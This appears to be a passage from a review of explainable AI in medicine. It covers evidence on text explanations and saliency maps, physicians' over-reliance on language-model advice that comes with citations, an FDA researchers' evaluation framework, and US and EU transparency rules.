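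### Explanations for text

The evidence for text comes mostly from readers other than clinicians and explanations other than saliency maps. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) had 4,302 online workers classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, randomly assigning them to no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance. These workers were members of the public, who find reports full of medical terms hard to read. Clinicians may need less help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts.

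*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study then compared advice that came with a supporting citation with advice that did not:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
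| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The two groups of answers may have differed in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole gap. A citation is also different from a saliency score, but highlighted words in a note, like a citation, point to text that appears to support the AI's answer. They could therefore also increase agreement whether the answer is right or wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from the clinical literature that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

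### The dispute over clinical use

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations computed after the fact give false reassurance about individual patients. Chapagai and colleagues see their results as support for this view.

The evidence that a saliency method is faithful is an average over many images, but a clinician has to decide about one patient. In practice, nobody runs a perturbation test to check whether that patient's map is faithful. Even a faithful map shows only which part of the image influenced the classifier, so the clinician still has to guess what feature there mattered.

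Every diagnostic test relies on averages, so relying on them doesn't by itself disqualify a saliency map. A blood test is useful for one patient because earlier studies measured how often it is wrong. The objection is stronger against saliency maps because a plausible map has no comparable record of predicting correctness. When Chapagai and colleagues measured how well plausibility predicted correctness, the result was close to chance at two of three sites and changed direction at the third.

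Saliency maps are easier to justify when the user can check what they suggest. A developer who audits a classifier sees thousands of maps and can follow up an odd one by editing the image. A false lead then wastes some time but harms no patient. Maps contributed to this kind of investigation of the networks that used text and arrows to detect COVID-19. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls these methods crucial for auditing the opaque models now in clinical use, but says there is a strong argument for preferring models that are interpretable by design when they perform as well. An audit that finds nothing odd is weak evidence of safety, because maps did poorly at revealing planted shortcuts that nobody was looking for.

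Highlights are also useful in long notes. A coder who has to confirm a dozen billing codes in a 1,500-word summary needs to find the relevant sentences quickly. If the software highlights "endocarditis", the coder can read the sentence and judge whether it justifies the code. This helps even if the model relied on something else, because the coder is judging the note itself. A heatmap rarely allows this kind of check, because recognising whether a patch of lung is diseased is the task the radiologist wanted help with.

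Even in this use, a coder may stop at the highlighted sentence and miss one that contradicts it further down, or skim past the "no" in "no pneumonia". A trial could compare coders' speed and errors with and without highlights, including on notes for which the model suggests a wrong code.

### What regulators ask for

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to assess explanations in January 2026. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026) sets out four criteria, to be tested in this order:

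1. Consistency: the explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly, for example through noise or rotation.
2. Plausibility, measured against experts' markings.
3. Fidelity, the framework's word for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness: it helps clinicians do the task better or faster.

Developers can test the first three on existing images, and only explanations that pass go on to a study with clinicians. The framework sets no pass marks, so developers have to justify their own for each application. It carries a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA policy.

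Checking plausibility before faithfulness can hide a classifier's use of shortcuts. *Evaluating Explainability* gives the example of a map that highlights patient information in the background because a flawed classifier uses it. This map is faithful but implausible, so a strict plausibility filter would reject it before anyone tested its faithfulness, and would discard the evidence of the flaw. However, the framework advises developers to evaluate plausibility and faithfulness independently, which is safer than requiring a map to pass one test before it is given the other.

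Its demonstration of fidelity is also open to question. In synthetic mammograms, the researchers erased the region that was brightest on the saliency map and ran the model again. In one example, the prediction stayed the same but the map changed greatly, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. Under a deletion test, the unchanged prediction would be evidence against the map, because the prediction did not depend on the region the map marked as most important.

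Current US rules don't require a saliency map. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, software that analyses medical images remains subject to FDA oversight as a medical device, whatever explanations it offers. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency. Under these principles, developers should tell users about a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and, where appropriate, how the model works.

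European law doesn't give patients a general right to a technical explanation of an AI-assisted diagnosis either. The General Data Protection Regulation requires transparency for certain automated decisions. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their providers will have to make them transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions on human oversight, performance and limitations. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations for these devices to 2 August 2028. The act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but this right doesn't apply to medical devices.
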